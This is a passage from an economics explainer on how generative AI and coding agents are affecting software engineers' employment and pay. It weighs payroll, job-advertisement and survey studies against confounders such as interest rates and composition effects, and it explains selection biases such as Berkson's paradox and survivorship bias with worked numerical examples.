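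The one change in Danish employment records was that chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupations, most clearly into IT support and office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. The switchers are a small group who chose to move, so chatbots may not be the cause. But if AI does help outsiders take up technical work, beginners face new competitors as well as fewer openings.

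### Interest rates, over-hiring, offshoring and graduates

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for how strongly each occupation reacted to past changes in interest rates, their estimate for young workers changes only from 17.9% to 17.8%. This test is weaker than it looks because the measure mostly reflects construction and manufacturing, which react strongly to rates but have little exposure to AI. It is also based on rate changes before 2020, when fewer software firms relied on cheap funding. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell.

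Over-hiring explains part of the fall. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020 and has since dropped by about 30. If the drop were only the boom unwinding, it should have stopped around the end of 2022, when the 13 points were gone, but it continued for another 17 points. Firms could have overcorrected by hiring too few people after hiring too many, though three and a half years is a long time for that to last.

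In the payroll study, the gap is almost as large without computer occupations (19.0 points against 19.3) and only slightly smaller without technology firms (16.6). This is the study's best evidence that a technology slump doesn't explain the gap. It shows that something besides a slump is affecting receptionists and accountants, but it shows much less about software developers, because the test leaves them out. A slump could account for most of the fall in junior developers' jobs even if AI accounted for most of the fall in junior accountants' jobs. The study of Copilot contract dates better separates the effects of AI from those of a slump, but its estimates of Copilot's share of the decline range from a tenth to a half.

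The Stanford lab notes that, with the fullest set of controls, the falls in employment in AI-exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier falls probably had other causes. This is plausible for software, because the tools of 2023 were limited and large companies were slow to buy them.

Offshoring is hard to test with American payroll data, which don't include jobs that have moved abroad. If firms were moving remote-friendly work to cheaper countries, young people's employment should hold up in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done remotely, such as bank teller. It fell in those jobs too, but nearly all software work can be done remotely, so this test is again weak evidence about programmers. The most direct evidence is still the Copilot study, which found no shift towards India, though its estimate is imprecise.

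Remote work may also matter, since beginners are harder to train remotely. A study of online profiles and job advertisements by Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for most of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regressions on payroll data and found that AI exposure kept its effect while remote work lost its own, and this disagreement has not been resolved. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

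A larger supply of computer science graduates would make it harder for each of them to find work, but it wouldn't reduce the number of jobs. If anything, it should push starting pay down and employment up, whereas young developers' employment has fallen and their pay has held up. So supply can explain some of the frustration among graduates, but not the fall in employment in the payroll data, which requires employers to want fewer juniors, at least at current salaries.

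Together, these explanations fit a fall in junior hiring that began when the boom ended and that AI then deepened and prolonged. AI's share of the fall in software is still uncertain, and economy-wide data alone can't narrow the range much.

### What age can show about skill

A gap between young and old workers in the same occupation suggests that employers value something older workers have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that AI replaces codified knowledge, learned from books and manuals, and complements tacit knowledge, learned through practice. To test this, they had a language model score 7,514 job titles on their reliance on each. Programming and standard testing procedures count as codified, while coaching, judging quality and solving ill-defined problems count as tacit. Employment grew more slowly for young people in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and faster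 for older people in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

For software, this would mean that knowing a language's syntax and libraries has lost value, while knowing why last year's design failed has gained value. The evidence for the gain is stronger. When the researchers control for education, the link between tacit knowledge and senior employment remains significant, but the link between codified knowledge and weak junior employment does not.

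Part of any age gap, however, arises because younger age groups depend more on new hires. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers aged 22 to 25, all of whom joined at 22, and 100 in their forties. Each year, 25 of the young engineers turn 26 and 25 new ones join, while five of the older ones leave and five join. If the firm cuts all its hiring by a fifth, it hires 20 young engineers and four older ones, so after a year it has 95 young engineers and 99 older ones. The young group has shrunk five times as much, even though the firm values everyone's skills as before.

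Comparing young workers in exposed jobs with young workers in other jobs removes only some of this distortion. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their new hires start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze affects that age group more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap also appears in jobs that don't need a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had also left that age group by June 2026, so the fall in the group's employment mostly reflects younger people whom firms never hired, not people who lost their jobs. These younger people had more of their schooling during the pandemic, and if they were less well prepared, employers would have had a reason to avoid hiring them even without AI.

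Each age group also includes people with very different abilities. A 25-year-old who has maintained an open-source project since school may be better at reviewing code than a 45-year-old who retrained last year, but in the payroll data the first belongs to the threatened age group and the second to the safe one. An older engineer may also keep a job because dismissal is expensive or because nobody else understands the company's payment system, and neither reason would help that engineer get hired elsewhere.

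## What advertised pay shows

Many job advertisements list the skills an employer wants beside the salary it offers, whereas payroll records don't show which skills employers are paying for. Advertised pay also responds sooner, since a firm can raise the salary in its next advertisement without changing anyone else's pay. But the mix of advertised jobs also changes, so average advertised pay can rise a lot even if no employer offers more for the same engineer.

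### A 46% rise

On 17 September 2026, Jack Kennedy of Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, published an analysis of American job advertisements that state a salary. He ranked occupations by how much of their skill set generative AI could perform or reshape. Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026) reports that advertised pay has risen by about 46% since 2021 in the most exposed third of occupations, which includes software development, data analysis, marketing and banking. It has risen by 25% in the least exposed third, which includes nursing, cleaning and food service. Pay in the two groups moved together for a year after ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened around 2024.

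Over the same period, employers hiring for the most exposed occupations shifted their advertisements towards experienced people. Entry-level jobs fell from 29% to 10% of the advertisements that listed a salary, and senior jobs rose from 22% to 47%. The shift was about a third as large in the least exposed occupations.

A shift toward senior roles raises average advertised pay through a composition effect, even if pay at each level stays the same. If a firm offers juniors 100 and seniors 200, and the senior share of its advertisements rises from half to four-fifths, its average rises from 150 to 180.

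The table does the same calculation with Indeed's shares. The pay levels are invented and stay constant.

| Level | Pay | Share of advertisements, 2021 | Share of advertisements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 70 | 29% | 10% |
| Middle | 100 | 49% | 43% |
| Senior | 150 | 22% | 47% |
| Average pay | | 102 | 121 |

The change in mix alone raises average pay by 18%. A shift a third as large would raise it by about 6% in the least exposed occupations, leaving a gap of roughly 11% between the two groups. The actual gap is 17% (1.46 / 1.25), so at these pay levels the change in mix would explain about two-thirds of it.

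Kennedy used three regression models to estimate how much faster advertised pay grew in exposed jobs than in others after ChatGPT's release. Each model holds something different constant.

| Held constant | Extra growth in exposed jobs | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of occupations | 5.7% | Yes |
| Job title | 4.7% | Yes |
| Mix of seniority within each occupation | 2.4% | No |

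Kennedy warns that the last model may over-correct. If AI caused employers to stop advertising for juniors, the shift towards seniors is part of AI's effect, and holding seniority constant removes that part. But the return to a skill is what employers pay for the same ability, and the last model comes closest to measuring that. It estimates an increase of 2.4%, but the true figure could be zero, so this is weak evidence that employers now pay more for the same ability.

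Duprey (2026), in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs*, interprets the drop from 5.7% to 2.4% as a sign that most of the premium is for experience in directing AI systems. The drop isn't enough to establish this, because the models don't measure who directs AI. The same drop would appear if employers had stopped advertising junior jobs and offered seniors the same pay as before.

Growth in advertised senior pay is better evidence that the return to experience is rising. Since 2021, it has grown by 45% in occupations exposed to AI and by 28% in others, while at entry level the gap is only two points. When Kennedy measured growth from 2022 instead, the gap was much more even across levels, at about five points for beginners, so part of the seniors' lead probably dates from the hiring boom before ChatGPT. Kennedy treats the differences by level as suggestive because most of the estimates behind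 them were not statistically significant. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that wages are rising in exposed occupations that place a high value on experience and tacit knowledge, which also suggests a rising return to experience.

### What happened in software itself

All these figures cover the whole exposed third of occupations, including bankers and marketers. For software development alone, Indeed Hiring Lab classed 69.3% of advertisements in early 2026 as senior and 4.5% as entry-level. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology job advertisements rose by about nine percentage points. By this count, most of that rise came from a 7.7-point fall in the share for people with two to four years' experience. The entry-level share was already small and fell by only a little over one point.

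The fall from 29% to 10% looks so much steeper partly because it covers other occupations and a different period. The figures also include only advertisements that list a salary. Several states, including California and New York, began requiring employers to publish salaries during these years. If technology firms that mostly recruit seniors started publishing salaries as a result, the senior share of these advertisements would rise even if the firms' hiring didn't change.

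The number of senior advertisements can fall even as their share rises. At the end of 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab counted 34% fewer technology advertisements than before the pandemic. If 60 of every 100 had been for seniors before the pandemic, and the senior share rose to 69% as the total fell to 66, only about 46 senior advertisements would remain. Across all occupations, the number of senior advertisements grew 14.7% in the year to May 2026.

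The label "senior" is also less reliable than it sounds. Indeed's software assigns it based on the duties and training described in the job ad, typically to jobs that require five or more years' experience. If an employer adds "review the work of AI agents" to a job that a fairly new engineer could still fill, the software might rate the job a level higher.

### Studies that find lower pay

Two other studies found that pay moved in the opposite direction to Indeed's finding. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) compared occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure. In official wage statistics, the higher exposure was associated with a 4.9% fall in pay and no detectable change in employment. In data from Revelio, a company that collects job advertisements and career histories, it was associated with falls of 8.7% in advertised pay and 10.8% in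 starting pay. Changes in who held the jobs did not explain the falls.

Economists Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, at the investment firm Apollo, also found slower pay growth. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reports that after 2023, inflation-adjusted wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. The highly exposed group was small, with only 11 of the study's 321 occupations, according to a CNBC report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026).

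In the same report, Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, calls the sample too small to be convincing. He also raises a problem that affects every comparison of this type. If AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings elsewhere and bid up other workers' pay. Programmers would then earn less relative to those workers, even with no cut in their own pay.

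No simple correction reconciles these results with Indeed's. The studies use different data and different measures of exposure, and all of them average over occupations in which AI may have opposite effects. Autor and Thompson argue that exposure raises pay where AI takes the easy tasks and lowers it where AI takes the expert ones. If they are right, the average over a third of all occupations depends on how many of each kind it contains, and it reveals little about software engineers in particular. In the payroll records, basic salaries barely diverged, a result between the other two.

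### The premium for AI skills

Employers also advertise higher pay when they ask for AI skills. On 4 December 2026, NextChapter's *AI Skills Salary Premium*, which the careers company updates daily, covered 13,222 American advertisements that asked for a specific AI skill and stated a salary. Their median pay was $195,000, compared with $133,000 for 19,423 advertisements that never mentioned AI, a raw premium of 46.7%.

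Many of the AI jobs are more senior or in richer industries. When NextChapter compared only advertisements for the same function, level and industry, the premium fell to 19.8%, or about $32,000 a year. The drop varies a lot between functions.

| Function | Raw premium | Premium after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Data and analytics | 58.2% | 43.6% |
| Engineering | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Security | 52.5% | 12.5% |
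| Product management | 16.7% | 8.6% |

Even the matched figure doesn't measure how much a skill raises pay. A well-funded company in San Francisco and a small one in Ohio can be in the same industry and advertise the same level of job, but the San Francisco company is more likely to pay more and to mention AI. NextChapter warns that its figures don't show that learning an AI skill causes a raise.

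Other headline premiums range widely. The labour-market data firm Lightcast found a premium of 28%, or about $18,000, using more than 1.3 billion advertisements worldwide, while Smith (2026) reports 62% from the consultancy PwC. Glassdoor's *Conversation starter* made a narrower comparison between advertisements from January to July 2025 for the same role with and without AI in the job title. Advertised pay with AI in the title was 6% higher for solutions engineers and 1% higher for data engineers, but 6% lower for machine learning engineers and 12% lower for full-stack engineers, who work on both the user interface and the server side of an application.

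### Building AI and using it

The term "AI skills" covers two kinds of work. Some engineers build AI systems, for instance by training a model or connecting one to a company's customer records and measuring how often it gives wrong answers. Others build ordinary software, such as invoicing software, and use AI to write the code. Only the second group's pay shows how coding assistants have changed the value of ordinary engineering skills.

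Most counts of AI job advertisements mix machine learning and data science jobs with jobs that involve generative AI. Indeed's tracker, for example, looks for "Machine Learning" and "Data Science" as well as "Chat GPT" and "Large Language Models". At least a fifth of software development advertisements contained such a term by December 2025. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) cites Indeed research that found about a quarter of the jobs that mentioned AI did so performatively, with phrases such as "we are an AI-first company".

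Average pay in advertisements that ask for AI skills can suggest a premium for engineers who use coding assistants, even if only engineers who build AI systems receive one. Suppose half of these advertisements are for engineers who build AI systems, at $220,000, and half are for engineers who use coding assistants, at $150,000, the same as ordinary engineering jobs. The average is $185,000, a 23% premium over ordinary jobs, but the engineers who use assistants receive none of it.

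This fits the pattern across functions, where the largest matched premium is in data and analytics, a field in which an AI skill more often means working on models. Using an assistant is also likely to earn little extra pay, because a skill earns a premium while it is scarce, and so many developers now use these tools that METR struggled to find people willing to work without them. Being unusually good at directing agents and catching their mistakes may well be scarce, but an advertisement that asks for "experience with AI tools" doesn't distinguish that ability from ordinary use.

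Many employers ask for AI skills without paying extra for them. CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* describes a survey by the pay-data company Payscale in which more than 60% of firms had updated their job listings to attract people with AI skills, but 55% offered no premium for them.

Existing staff may also miss out on premiums that firms offer to recruits. IANS's *Over 50 pc AI-exposed workers see stagnant pay despite hiring premiums* (2026) describes an Indeed survey in India in which 66% of employers claimed to offer significant premiums for AI-skilled roles. Among workers who dealt with AI every day, 36% reported no change in pay and 18% reported a fall. The survey can't show that AI skills went unrewarded, because the published figures don't include workers who never deal with AI, and their pay may have done just as badly.

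If firms pay a premium mainly to new hires, workers mostly have to change jobs to get it. Azar and colleagues found that workers more exposed to AI change employers significantly less often, so fewer of them would get the premium.

### Pricing a single programming skill

The premium for AI is a single figure for a very broad category of skills. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (Feng, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates prices for narrower skills by combining a pay survey with records from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Each question is tagged with the tools and concepts it involves. The study used over 18 million questions to group tags that tend to appear together, which produced 237 skills. It left programming languages out of the groups because a programmer can use the same skill in several languages.

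They then estimated each skill's value using Stack Overflow's 2023 survey, in which about 12,000 Americans reported their salary and the technologies they used. They estimated the salary of each person who answered questions on the site by averaging the salaries of the 300 survey respondents with the most similar technologies, giving more weight to closer matches. A skill's value is the average of these estimated salaries across everyone who answered questions about it, with more weight on people who answered more.

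Suppose there are two respondents instead of 300. One earns $180,000 and shares three technologies with a user, and the other earns $100,000 and shares one. The user's estimated salary is (3 × 180,000 + 1 × 100,000) / 4 = $160,000. If this user wrote 30 answers about data pipelines, and a second user with an estimated salary of $120,000 wrote ten, the value of the skill is (30 × 160,000 + 10 × 120,000) / 40 = $150,000.

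Feng and colleagues checked the values against the salaries in 3,949 job advertisements from the technology forum Hacker News. Jobs whose required skills had a 10% higher average value offered about 9% more pay. The table shows the five lowest-valued and five highest-valued skills listed in *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (Wachs, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

| Lowest value | Salary | Highest value | Salary |
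|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress website themes | $98,408 | iPhone app interfaces | $152,063 |
| PDF reports from web pages | $105,580 | Mobile apps with modern networking | $151,121 |
| Embedding videos in web pages | $106,127 | Mobile apps that work offline | $150,377 |
| Web applications in the Symfony framework | $106,191 | Real-time data processing | $148,385 |
| Payment systems for online shops | $107,652 | Routing requests on a server with Kotlin and ASP.NET | $147,525 |

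Advertised pay is low for routine web development, which Wachs and colleagues describe as mature work that has become a commodity over two decades. Pay is high for skills such as automating software releases and writing programs that run many calculations at once.

These are average salaries of people who have a skill, so they don't measure how much learning it would raise someone's pay. A WordPress developer who learned to build iPhone apps might not gain $54,000, because iPhone developers may also have more experience or work for richer companies. Employers also rarely hire for a single skill. In the Hacker News advertisements, a job had a 1% chance of requiring a given skill if the skill was unrelated to the job's other requirements, and about a 20% chance if it was closely related.

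The records also suggest why highly paid skills stay scarce. Over a year, programmers had a 14.3% chance of taking up a skill closely related to what they already knew, and a 0.9% chance of taking up an unrelated one. They also tended to take up less valuable skills, perhaps because these are easier to learn. Python programmers, however, tended to move towards more valuable skills.

The Stack Overflow data end in June 2023, so the prices describe the market just before coding agents and can't show how AI has changed it. AI could threaten the highest-paid skills as well as the lowest-paid. Agents are now good at small, well-specified web tasks, but the surge in new iPhone apps suggests they also help people build mobile apps. If more people can build an acceptable app, the skills with the highest prices on the list may become less scarce.

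The list also leaves out much of an engineer's job because Stack Overflow's questions concern specific technical problems. It gives no pay figures for working out what a customer wants, reviewing a colleague's change or deciding whether a release is safe. Bottleneck models predict that these skills will gain the most value while agents mainly write code.

### Pay that advertisements leave out

An employer may pay the person it hires a different salary from the one it advertised, or hire nobody. Many advertisements give a range, and NextChapter takes the midpoint, so an engineer who negotiates the top of a $160,000 to $240,000 range earns 20% more than the recorded figure. Advertisements for salaried jobs also miss many contractors. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that advertised pay rose by 2.9% for salaried jobs between early 2025 and early 2026 but by only 1.7% for hourly ones.

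According to Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026), employers are paying the premium for AI skills through bonuses and performance pools because their official salary ranges have not caught up. If so, advertised salaries understate what people with these skills receive.

The largest omission from advertised pay, as from the payroll records, is equity, meaning shares in the company. If a bank offers a senior engineer $210,000 and an AI company offers $210,000 plus $200,000 a year in shares, the two jobs look identical in salary data. They would still look identical if the AI company doubled the shares to attract people who direct agents well. Senior engineers at successful technology firms tend to receive the most equity, so advertisements probably understate the gap between their pay and everyone else's, and could miss a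 rise in that gap entirely.

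## Studying only the top earners: what it reveals and hides

Because job advertisements leave out shares, researchers may instead study the engineers who earn the most and look for what they have in common. Recruiters, toolmakers and journalists publish many studies like this. Social scientists call the method selecting on the outcome, because the researcher chooses whom to study by the result to be explained, in this case high pay. The method can make useless skills look valuable and hide the value of useful ones.

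### Who publishes these studies, and what they sell

*What Remote Software Developers Earning $100K+ Do Differently*, from Arc, a job site for remote developers, uses a survey of 3,070 developers from December 2021 to May 2022. It compares the 10.2% who earned at least $100,000 a year with the rest. The high earners more often worked for American employers and public companies. They were less often front-end developers, who build the part of a program that users see. Arc advises readers to make similar choices.

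Tables that rank programming languages by pay put different languages first. In *10 Highest Paying Programming Languages in 2026*, Chan, who co-founded the recruitment company Second Talent, ranks Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, first with median American pay of $200,000. Python is tenth at $125,000. ITPro's *Salaries for the least popular programming languages surge as much as 44%* reports that Clojure led Stack Overflow's 2022 survey, with a median of $106,644. Scala leads in *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025) by JetBrains, which sells code editors and directs readers of its survey to its own salary calculator.

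The highest-paid languages are all niche. Scala, for example, is the main language of only 2% of developers. Small samples are more likely to produce extreme averages by chance. If pay has a standard deviation of $50,000 in every language, the average of 25 sampled developers will typically be off by about $10,000, and the average of 2,500 by about $1,000. If 40 languages had identical true average pay, a rare language would probably still rank first and another rare one last.

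The third kind of study surveys managers. Karat, which conducts technical interviews for employers, surveyed 400 engineering leaders in the United States, India and China. Its *Engineering Interviews in 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of them think a strong engineer is worth at least three times their total pay. The figure was 55% in an earlier Karat survey, *Tech Hiring Trends*, and 75% in Karat's *AI Is Making Top Engineers More Valuable* (2026). According to GeekWire, a technology news site, 59% of the same leaders said weak engineers add nothing or do harm, and Karat released the 73% figure alongside a new product for evaluating engineers. Both findings help Karat sell that product.

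Even if these answers are accurate, they measure how far an engineer's value exceeds their pay, not how much the engineer earns. An engineer who earns $200,000 a year and is worth $600,000 brings in $400,000 more than the employer pays them. If rival firms could see this, they would bid up the engineer's pay and the multiple would shrink. A multiple that stays high could mean that firms can't identify strong engineers before hiring them, that the engineers' knowledge is useful only where they work now, or that managers overrate their own staff. The first and last explanations have some support. On the first, 71% of the leaders said AI makes technical skills harder to assess. On the last, Karat's *How AI is changing software engineer hiring heading into 2025* divides American firms into top and lower performers. At the top performers, 58% of leaders said that even their average engineers were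 worth three times their pay, compared with 17% at the others.

### Everyone else uses agents too

Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, and a study of the 100 best paid finds that 90 use coding agents every day. Whether that is a reason to start using agents depends on the other 900 engineers, whom the study left out. The table shows three possibilities.

| Other engineers who use agents daily | Chance of top pay with daily use | Chance of top pay without it |
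|---|---|---|
| 450 of 900 | 17% | 2% |
| 810 of 900 | 10% | 10% |
| 873 of 900 | 9% | 27% |

In every row, the study would report that 90% of top earners use agents. In the middle row, 90% of all engineers use them too, so using them brings no return. In the last row, the engineers who don't use them are about three times as likely to be top earners.

The share of engineers who use AI is high and changing fast. JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026. Daily use of agents is rarer, but Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that it rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. If 60% of top earners used agents daily, that would be more than four times the general rate in 2025 but only 1.6 times the rate in April 2026. To compare the two groups fairly, researchers need to ask both the same question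 in the same month.

Arc did publish figures for both groups, so readers can use them to calculate the chance of earning $100,000 with and without each trait.

| Trait | Share of $100,000+ earners | Share of everyone else | Chance of $100,000+ with the trait | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the United States | 31.8% | 0.9% | 80% | 7% |
| Has an American employer | 61.5% | 19.9% | 26% | 5% |
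| Six or more years' experience | 68.5% | 35.8% | 18% | 5% |
| Team lead | 22.9% | 15.2% | 15% | 9% |
| Front-end developer | 12.4% | 27.2% | 5% | 12% |

Living in the United States is by far the strongest predictor, and it isn't a skill. The other rows also mix skill with other factors, because Arc didn't control for anything. Front-end developers might earn less because of the work, or because more of them are beginners or live in countries with lower pay.

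Royle (2026), in *Millennials are winning the AI talent wars*, a Fortune article based on LinkedIn research, says the best-paid AI managers have two things in common, a degree and being a man. Being a man is not a skill, so a trait's being common among top earners doesn't show that it is a skill that raises pay. The same applies to habits such as daily agent use, which reports on top earners present in the same way.

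### When a rich employer looks like a skill

Studying only top earners can also make two unrelated advantages look like opposites. Suppose 200 of 1,000 engineers are excellent designers and 200 work for a rich employer that pays everyone well. If the two advantages are unrelated, 40 engineers have both. If either is enough for top pay, there are 360 top earners. Among them, only 20% of those at the rich employer are excellent designers, compared with 100% of those elsewhere.

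| | Excellent designer | Not an excellent designer |
|---|---|---|
| Rich employer | 40 | 160 |
| Other employer | 160 | 0 |

Only 20% of top earners at rich employers are excellent designers, compared with all top earners elsewhere, who could enter the sample only by being excellent designers. The correlation between design skill and having a rich employer is −0.8 among the 360 top earners and zero among all 1,000 engineers. Someone who saw only the top earners might conclude that rich employers don't care about design. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

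Directing agents and knowing a codebase deeply could look like competing skills for the same reason. If either is enough for high pay, the top earners who are best at one will tend to be worse at the other, and a reader might think engineers have to choose between them.

A skill can also appear to raise pay because of where the people who have it work. According to JetBrains' *Life and work* (2025), large companies have nearly twice as many top earners as small ones, so anything more common at large companies will be more common among top earners. An analysis published on HackerNoon, a site for technology writers, covered about 11,000 American respondents to an older Stack Overflow survey and held experience, education and many other traits constant. Most languages had no detectable effect on pay. The exception was Hack, whose users earned 25% more. Facebook created Hack and few other companies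 use it, so the 25% is probably the premium for working at Facebook.

Comparing jobs at the same employer removes the effect of some employers paying more than others. MobiusEngine, which sells data on job advertisements, analysed 7,492 American advertisements from autumn 2026 in *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year*. Machine learning engineers had the highest median pay, at $205,000, compared with $170,500 for newer titles such as AI engineer. But among 147 employers that advertised both kinds of job, 62 offered more for the newer titles and 62 offered less, so the difference came from which employers used which title. Most employers did offer more for AI titles than for data jobs, such as data scientist or data analyst. Of 466 that advertised both, 331 offered more for the AI titles, typically by 20%.

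### A skill that everyone at the top has

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 engineers can trace a failure in a live payment system, and the company's 100 top earners are all among them. The skill is required to reach the top, but because every top earner has it, it can't explain why one earns $300,000 and another $500,000. A statistical model fitted only to those 100 would find no return to the skill. The problem is milder if the skill varies a little among top earners. If they all score between 8 and 10 on a debugging test that other engineers fail, the sample will still usually understate the link between score and pay.

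The top earners share the skill, but they also share the ability to type, and the sample doesn't show which of the two matters. A less careful study of the same 100 people might still list the skill among the things top earners have in common.

Programming knowledge is the skill most likely to be undervalued because of this mistake. Nearly all of today's highly paid engineers learned to program by hand, including those who now leave the coding to agents. A study of them can't show whether someone without that knowledge could do their jobs, but readers could easily take it as evidence that knowing how to program no longer raises pay.

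### People who left the sample

People who lost their jobs, or never got one, don't appear among top earners or in pay tables. In Chan's table, Solidity developers earn 60% more than Python developers. The table below uses Chan's two pay figures, but its other numbers are invented. It covers 100 engineers per language, all of whom specialised in that language four years ago.

| | Still in the specialism | Moved to other work | Average pay of all 100 |
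|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 30, at $200,000 | 70, at $90,000 | $123,000 |
| Python | 90, at $125,000 | 10, at $90,000 | $121,500 |

Solidity developers who stayed earn a 60% premium, but choosing Solidity paid only about 1% more on average, with a much greater risk of having to leave. Judging a skill only by the people who stayed is called survivorship bias. One cause of it in software now is that firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring, so many beginners have no software salary to count. A study of people with good salaries will therefore make their skills look better rewarded than they were.

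Self-employment raises the same difficulty. The share of respondents who work alone in their own business rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year, according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Stack Overflow suggests that agents let developers run a company by themselves. That is probably true of some, but others may work alone because they couldn't find a job. A profile of the best-paid solo developers would leave out the less successful ones.

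### Agents that come with the job title

High pay can lead to heavy use of AI instead of the other way round. Suppose a company pays its 200 senior engineers $200,000 each and its 800 juniors $100,000 each, whatever tools they use. It gives a generous budget for agents to 80% of the seniors, because it trusts them to use the money well, and to 30% of the juniors. The 400 engineers with a budget then earn $140,000 on average, 31% more than the roughly $107,000 average for the 600 without one, even though using agents doesn't raise anyone's pay.

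In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 52% of software architects and 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. Most executives probably reached their positions before agents worked well. The direction of the link between seniority and AI use also depends on the question asked. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that early and mid-career developers turn to AI as a first step more often than experienced ones do. A study that measured AI use this way might find that more use is associated with lower pay.

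Comparing people at the same level solves the problem in the invented company. In a real company it could overcorrect, because an engineer might have earned a promotion by using agents well, and comparing only within levels would hide that gain.

### What top earners' jobs contain

Top pay is a reasonable guide to which skills employers are competing for now. In MobiusEngine's data, 23.6% of advertisements with AI titles offered more than $214,670, a salary that only a tenth of American software developers exceed, compared with 0.9% of advertisements for data analysts. *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026), which draws on accounts from more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers, reports that employers and experienced engineers were struggling to find each other, but that people with certain skills were in strong demand, above all for AI-related positions.

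Employers' plans to pay more are weaker evidence than actual pay. *Despite fears AI will kill jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that 72% of employers told the recruitment firm Robert Half they would pay more for AI skills. But most firms in Payscale's survey offered no such premium.

High pay for a skill shows only that the skill is scarce compared with demand, and gives other people a reason to learn it. An engineer who starts learning it today will be paid whatever it is worth in a few years.

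Detailed accounts of well-paid engineers' work can also show which tasks remain once agents write the routine code, as Sumner's account of rewriting Bun did. Goedecke (2026), in *You have to beat the models at something*, suggests judging engineers by their value over replacement, or how much more they achieve than an average engineer would in the same position. By that standard, an engineer whose product earned $1 million deserves little credit if anyone in the job would have built it. The replacement is now partly an agent that costs about $100 a month.

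Goedecke, a software engineer, finds that agents now rarely make simple logic errors. Their mistakes mostly come from not knowing things, such as which of a company's systems a certain feature would usually go in, or that someone has already written the function they need. Goedecke therefore expects deep familiarity with a codebase and technical communication to stay valuable longest. Goedecke doubts that moving to harder kinds of programming will protect engineers, because agents couldn't reliably make working changes to large codebases at the start of 2026 but could by August.

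Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents use AI to write code in areas they know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to release, run or repair live systems. For specific answers, 72% turn to the people they work with. Only 7% trust AI with many tasks including important decisions. People may still do a task because it takes rare judgement, which would earn them more, but they may also do it just because their company hasn't yet let an agent do it.

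### Why the top may pull away

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can become huge differences in income. This happens when customers don't accept several mediocre performances in place of one good one and a seller can serve many customers at little extra cost, as a comedian on television can.

An example with two freelance engineers who maintain the checkout pages of 20 online shops shows how agents could create the second condition. The better engineer charges each shop $10,400 a year for work worth $10,500 to it. The other charges $10,000 for work worth $10,000, so every shop prefers the better engineer. Without agents, each can look after only ten shops, so they earn $104,000 and $100,000. With agents, each could look after 18. The better engineer takes 18 shops and earns $187,200, while the other keeps two and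 earns $20,000. The better engineer used to earn 4% more than the other and now earns more than nine times as much, though neither has become more skilled.

The example assumes fixed prices, but the weaker engineer would soon cut prices and the better one would have to follow. Both could end up worse off unless cheaper maintenance brought in more shops. Superstar pay therefore depends on a growing market as well as greater reach.

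For superstars to emerge, there must also be a difference in quality that agents don't erase. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, an agent erased the difference between students' web pages. If agents made the two engineers' checkout pages equally good, the shops would have no reason to prefer either. Agents that carry out one person's decisions, such as a choice of design, on a larger scale are more likely to create superstars than agents that make those decisions.

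Inside a company, engineers gain from their greater reach only if rivals compete to hire them or if they own shares.

Some recent evidence suggests that the pay gap between top engineers and the rest is widening. TechNode Global reports on a 2026 study by NodeFlair, a career platform in Singapore, that covered more than 230,000 salaries. Pay rose by 10.8% or more for senior engineers, leads and managers, by 5.3% for juniors and by 1.7% for mid-level engineers. For the top tenth of engineers, it rose by up to 19%. The gains at the top fit Rosen's theory, but the theory doesn't explain why juniors did better than mid-level engineers. The report gives no sign that NodeFlair followed the same people from year to year, so some of the seniors' gain may be a composition effect.

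### Pay for making AI

The difference between building AI and using it matters even more among top earners than in job advertisements, because many of the best-paid engineers now work at the companies that make AI. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the few people who know how to train very large models, and pay them partly in shares.

Startups show the same competition on a smaller scale. Carta sells software that startups use to manage their shares. Its *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* reports that the typical starting grant of shares for AI and machine learning engineers grew by 31% between January 2024 and February 2026, nearly three times as fast as for employees in general. The engineers' median salary rose by 9.1%. Carta sees startup pay dividing between companies built around AI and all the others (Dowd and Neville, 2026, *How AI is changing the compensation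 game for VC-backed startups*).

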